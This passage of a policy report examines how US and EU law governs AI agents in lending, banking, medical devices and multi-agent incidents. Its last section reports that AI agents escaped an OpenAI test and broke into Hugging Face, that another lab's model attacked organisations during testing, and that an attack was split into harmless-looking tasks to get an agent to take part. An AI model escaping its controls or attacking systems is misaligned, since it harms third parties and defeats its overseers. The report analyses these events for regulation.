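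Firms could pay more if they wait to add traceable records. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that cybersecurity regimes for cars already require end-to-end traceability of vehicle software, while no equivalent rule covers agents in power grids, robotics or communications networks. The paper predicts that the first audit-trail requirement across industries will follow an incident, when firms would have to add records to systems already in use. Carmakers have shown that they can meet such a requirement, though they have far more control over their suppliers than a small lender has over a large AI company.

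The records take less storage than one might expect. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications a day and its agent takes 50 steps on each. Over 25 months, that would produce about 38 million entries. At 20 kilobytes each, they would fill roughly 760 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Finding the relevant entries is harder, but the links between them let an investigator follow one refusal without reading everything else.

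A firm whose agents handle millions of small payments could keep full lineage for refusals, large payments and anything it can't reverse, and a plain log for the rest. Engineers who trace web services often keep only a sample of traces, which is fine for measuring speed but useless to a customer whose payment isn't in it. The firm would have to decide which actions need full lineage before the agents act, since it can't recover links it never recorded.

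Privacy is the most serious objection, because data protection law limits detailed logs. The lender can log less personal data by storing a reference to the applicant's pay slip in each entry instead of a copy, and it can restrict who may open the pay slip. If the lender later deletes the pay slip and keeps only a digital fingerprint of it, it can still check whether a copy she provides is the same document. But it could no longer read her income from its own files, so she would need to have kept her copy.

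## Where duties conflict and where none applies

Most of the rules that apply to a lender's AI agent repeat one another, and a lender can usually obey all of them at some extra cost. True contradictions are rare, partly because lawmakers have written exceptions to prevent them. Gaps where no duty applies are more serious, particularly when an agent's maker has no regulator or when several firms' agents cause a loss together.

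### One agent, many duties

Suppose the mortgage lender is a nonbank company in Colorado that sells loans to both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The table compares its duties from January 2027 with those a European bank using the same agent would have from December 2027, when the EU AI Act's high-risk rules begin.

| Task | American lender | European bank |
|---|---|---|
| Set policies for AI | Both buyers' contracts | AI Act; bank governance rules |
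| Verify income | Federal ability-to-repay rule, for loans it makes | Mortgage Credit Directive |
| Oversee the vendor | Both buyers' contracts | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) |
| Protect personal data | Federal financial privacy law; buyers' security terms | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); DORA; AI Act |
| Tell applicants about the technology | Colorado's law | AI Act; GDPR |
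| Explain a refusal | Regulation B; Colorado's law; sometimes the Fair Credit Reporting Act | AI Act; GDPR; Mortgage Credit Directive |
| Correct data or review the decision | Colorado's law; sometimes the Fair Credit Reporting Act | GDPR |
| Keep records | Regulation B; Colorado's law | AI Act; financial law |
| Report failures | Data breach laws | DORA; GDPR; AI Act |

If the American lender were a bank, it would also have to satisfy its federal or state supervisor. A federal override of state AI laws could remove some of the Colorado duties.

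Nannini and colleagues advise companies to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because these determine which laws apply. For example, an agent that processes invoices would come under EU securities law if it also gave investment advice.

Many of the duties in the table duplicate each other. Up to three American laws require the lender to explain a refusal, but one letter can satisfy them all. Where the periods for keeping records differ, the lender can follow the longest. The duplication mainly takes up staff time, though a lender that sends separate explanations may give an applicant two different reasons for the same refusal.

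Duties come closer to contradicting each other in bias testing. A lender can't easily tell whether its agent treats ethnic groups differently without knowing applicants' ethnicity, yet Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for it. Mortgage lenders avoid the problem because another federal law requires them to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A lender using the same agent for car loans would probably have to estimate ethnicity from names and addresses. EU data protection law also restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but the AI Act makes a limited exception for detecting bias.

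A similar problem arises when a lender reports an applicant for possible money laundering. The lender must not tell her about the report, but it still owes her reasons for a refusal. A trained employee can usually give the underlying facts, such as income the lender could not verify. An agent that writes its own letters might reveal too much, so the lender should not let it handle these cases.

### How the EU Act treats banks

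Banks generally do not have a second supervisor under the EU Act, because each country's financial supervisor normally enforces it when a bank uses a high-risk system in direct connection with financial services. A country may choose another authority if it ensures that this authority coordinates with the financial supervisor. For eurozone banks, the enforcing authority must also tell the European Central Bank (ECB) about anything relevant to the ECB's own supervision.

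The Act counts some existing banking controls as compliance. A bank that builds its own agent meets most of the Act's quality management duty by following EU rules on how banks govern themselves. It still needs a risk management system for the agent, a plan to monitor it after launch and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A bank that only uses someone else's agent can meet its duty to monitor that agent by following the same rules.

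This saves banks from setting up a second set of committees, but it works only if the existing ones pay attention to agents. The governance rules require clear responsibilities and sound risk controls in general terms, so a bank could have both and still never check whether its agent had refused people without permission. The other high-risk duties, such as human oversight and logging, still apply.

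The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank regulation across the EU, compared the Act with banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. That seems right for the texts, but much of the difficulty will come from fitting together controls that different departments of a bank already run.

### Two reports of one failure

DORA, the EU's regulation on financial firms' resilience to technology failures, has applied since January 2025. Under it, a bank must notify its supervisor of an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. The bank must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time for the most serious ones.

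DORA mainly covers disrupted services and compromised data, while the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

Suppose an attacker takes over a bank's mortgage agent, stops new applications for a day and makes the agent refuse everyone with a foreign name. The bank may have to report the disruption under DORA, while the agent's provider may have to report the discrimination under the AI Act. If the bank built the agent, it could have to file both reports. The bank may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours if the attacker obtained personal data.

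The AI Act reduces this overlap. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on a provider, the Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If DORA's duties count as equivalent, the bank would report the outage only to its financial supervisor, and would report the discrimination separately under the Act.

A single wrongful refusal would probably trigger neither report. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance would require a report on fundamental rights only when the interference is significant and large-scale, such as credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas. That threshold would spare authorities from handling many minor reports, but they would learn about swapped digits only after the error had harmed many people.

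### Medical devices under two regimes

An agent that adjusts insulin doses would normally need approval from an outside body under the EU's medical device rules. That requirement also makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act, with duties that apply from August 2028. The maker can use one set of technical documents for both laws and have the same body assess compliance with both, if that body is qualified. If the agent injures a patient, the maker reports the injury under the device rules and must file a separate report under the AI Act only for a breach of fundamental rights.

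The rules on updates are harder to reconcile because each regime has its own test for when a change needs a new assessment. A new language model inside the insulin agent might count as minor under one test and major under the other, and the maker would have to meet the stricter one. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime and relying mostly on device law. This would reduce paperwork, but device law would then need to cover human oversight and logging in more detail.

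Colorado's exemption for medical devices avoids such an overlap, but at the cost of patients' rights to explanation and review.

### Keeping logs while keeping less data

The AI Act's logging duty and the GDPR's limits on keeping personal data conflict less than they appear to. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR also lets a firm refuse to erase data that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so an applicant can't make a bank delete the logs that the Act requires.

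The conflict begins when a bank wants to keep more than the law clearly requires. A full record of a mortgage decision might include every document the agent read. A bank statement can show payments to a cancer clinic or a trade union, and the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health and union membership. The bank needs the income figure to explain a refusal, but it would struggle to justify copying the whole statement into the log at each step. Because the Act describes logs only in general terms, the bank cannot cite an express duty to keep each item.

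A sensible compromise is for the bank to keep the full evidence while the applicant can still challenge the decision, and afterwards to keep only the links, permissions and figures. The bank could then no longer rerun the case. It can erase a false income figure from the agent's memory and still keep it in the log for investigators.

### Agents that bank guidance leaves out

Because SR 26-2 excludes agents, an American bank has to decide which department is responsible for them. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, Certavixx Technologies warns that model risk, cybersecurity and vendor management teams may each look after one component, leaving nobody responsible for what the whole system has permission to do.

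The company would have banks govern the whole system, including its tools, permissions, memory and points of human approval. Like the OCC's framework for examiners, its approach would base controls on what a system may do and the harm it could cause. A bank could not avoid those controls by calling a payment agent a "workflow tool".

The Financial Stability Board's draft practices include identifiers for each agent, lists of prohibited actions, two approvals for financial transactions, audit trails and emergency stops. Certavixx Technologies objects to presenting these as options to choose from, because a bank could treat good work in one area as making up for neglect in another. It wants minimum requirements, so that nothing could compensate for unrestricted access to customers' money or an untested emergency stop. The company may profit from stricter requirements, but its argument for minimum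 requirements is good, because even an excellent policy document can't stop a payment.

Sector regulators are best placed to close this gap because they already examine banks. They could issue short guidance based on a system's authority to act, and make clear that supervisors may criticise a bank for ignoring it. Banks would have to classify many systems that can act, including simple old ones, which could heavily burden a small bank. The guidance would not cover nonbank lenders, although they make a large share of American mortgages.

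### Vendors that nobody examines

In *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You*, Barilone (2026) reminds mortgage servicers that a lender can't escape responsibility by blaming its vendor's AI. But being responsible doesn't give the lender the information it needs to check the vendor.

American regulators have some power to obtain that information. Federal bank supervisors can examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has similar powers over companies that serve mortgage lenders. In practice, examiners may never review a small vendor. Barilone reported in July 2026 that the bureau had issued no consent orders against mortgage servicers that year and that its enforcement staff faced an 80% cut.

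Vendors often publish too little voluntarily to fill the gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 30 widely used agents, with 45 entries for each. Eight entries per agent concern safety, and 135 of these 240 safety entries were blank.

| What the index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
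| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of actions, with the model's visible reasoning | 10 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as on its model | 4 |

Vendors disclosed the least about products for businesses, with 66% of safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Vendors of business products more often advertised security and data protection credentials, such as SOC 2 reports, but these don't show how often an agent misreads a pay slip. One vendor said an outside firm had tested its defences against intruders but published neither the method nor the results.

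The index records what companies published by the end of 2025, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as one that checks income. Smaller, specialised vendors may well disclose even less, though the index can't show this.

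DORA offers a partial solution for finance. EU authorities can directly oversee technology companies that are critical to the financial system, and banks must obtain contractual rights to inspect suppliers that support their important functions. A small income-checking company would hardly count as critical. A general law that binds developers, like the EU Act or Colorado's, is more likely to reach it. The developer would have to pay for testing and documentation, which is easier for a large company, and borrowers would bear some of the cost. Giving customers detailed test results in confidence could limit the risk that attackers use them.

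### One assistant and several regulators

Suppose a patient asks her personal assistant to pay a $1,200 clinic bill, sell enough shares to cover it and book a follow-up appointment. The assistant reads the bill as $12,000, sells ten times as many shares as it should and overpays the clinic.

The broker carried out a valid order, and the bank made a payment that she will probably be responsible for. The clinic owes her a refund, but that won't undo the sale of her shares or any tax on the gain. Each regulated firm did its part correctly. The assistant's maker may have no sector regulator, and the American health privacy law usually doesn't cover an app that a patient has chosen herself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it doesn't routinely examine companies as a bank supervisor does.

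The EU has a similar gap. Paying a bill, selling shares and booking an appointment would not normally make the assistant high-risk, so its maker would mainly face transparency and data protection duties. Some existing products also make it hard for the user to catch the mistake. Staufer and colleagues found that with five of the 30 agents, users could not easily intervene once a task had begun.

A general baseline with sector rules on top seems the best fit. The general law could require the maker to ensure that the assistant stays within the user's limits, asks her before taking actions that are hard to reverse, and gives her a record of the whole session. Financial and health regulators could then decide which trades, payments or medical requests need confirmation. But too many confirmations would make the assistant tedious to use, and people would start to approve them without reading.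 The record would also put her financial and health information in one file, which would be valuable to a thief.

### Agents that cause harm together

The EU's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes that one system causes one incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and share values fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. It also cites a cyberattack in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless to the AI agent. In cases like these, every company could check its own logs and find nothing to report.

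The Act is somewhat broader than the draft guidance, because its definition includes harm to which a system "indirectly leads". Better guidance could therefore help without a new statute. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise harm from interacting systems and harm that builds up over many events. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have a way to report incidents, since an outsider may notice a pattern that no single provider can see.

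Securities regulators have dealt with part of this problem. After the flash crash, the SEC introduced automatic pauses in trading when a share's price moves too far too fast. It also required exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database that tracks orders from one firm to another. Investigators can use it to reconstruct a crash without asking each firm what happened, although it doesn't record why a trading program placed an order.

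The database took about a decade to build and has cost the industry well over $100 million a year. Share orders are also much more uniform than messages between a lender's agent and a vendor's. A central record of all such messages would be extremely expensive and would collect a lot of private information. A cheaper general rule would require each firm to keep its own records with shared identifiers and to hand them over when an authority investigates. This would help investigators but would not stop a chain of errors in progress, so sector regulators would still need emergency pauses for fast-moving activities such as trading.

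### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems, harming a company that had no part in the test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under general state laws that long predate AI agents. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He calls its conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

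California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of its unfair competition law, any profits from the violations, and an order to change OpenAI's practices. The order could matter more than the penalties, since even 10,000 violations would cost each defendant only $25 million. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, OpenAI could hardly defend itself by arguing that the attack was unforeseeable.

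The suit shows that a state can act without a special AI statute. But courts act slowly, usually after the harm, and other laboratories can learn very little from nuisance law about how securely they must run a test.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A breach of the AI Act could bring a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales.

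It is uncertain whether the Act applies, because it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers therefore argue that the companies' tests were outside the law. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, in the Commission's view, makers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model.

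Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, suggests reading these provisions together so that a company that deploys a model internally would have to follow the Act unless the model served only scientific research. Testing before internal deployment would arguably remain exempt. On this reading, the outcome would depend on how OpenAI had used each model before the break-in. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

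The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly. The Commission's reading serves the law's purpose better, since the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The companies' reading has more support in the Act's structure, because the Act is a product law, and duties under such laws usually begin when a product reaches the market.

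American reporting laws may not have covered the break-in either. California, New York and Illinois recognize the same four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to evade its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the incident met all of these conditions. Even a mandatory report would need little more than the date and a short summary.

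No sector regulator could easily close this gap, because AI laboratories don't belong to a licensed industry. A general law for developers could close it if the law covered models in internal use and required reports of serious security failures before anyone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency update the list of reportable events and demand details. They suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents and confidentiality for trade secrets to limit the burden.

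Such a law could also discourage testing. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments reveal, it can reduce its obligations by looking less carefully. The law would therefore have to set a minimum standard for assessments, and the agency would need enough technical staff to recognise a poor assessment.
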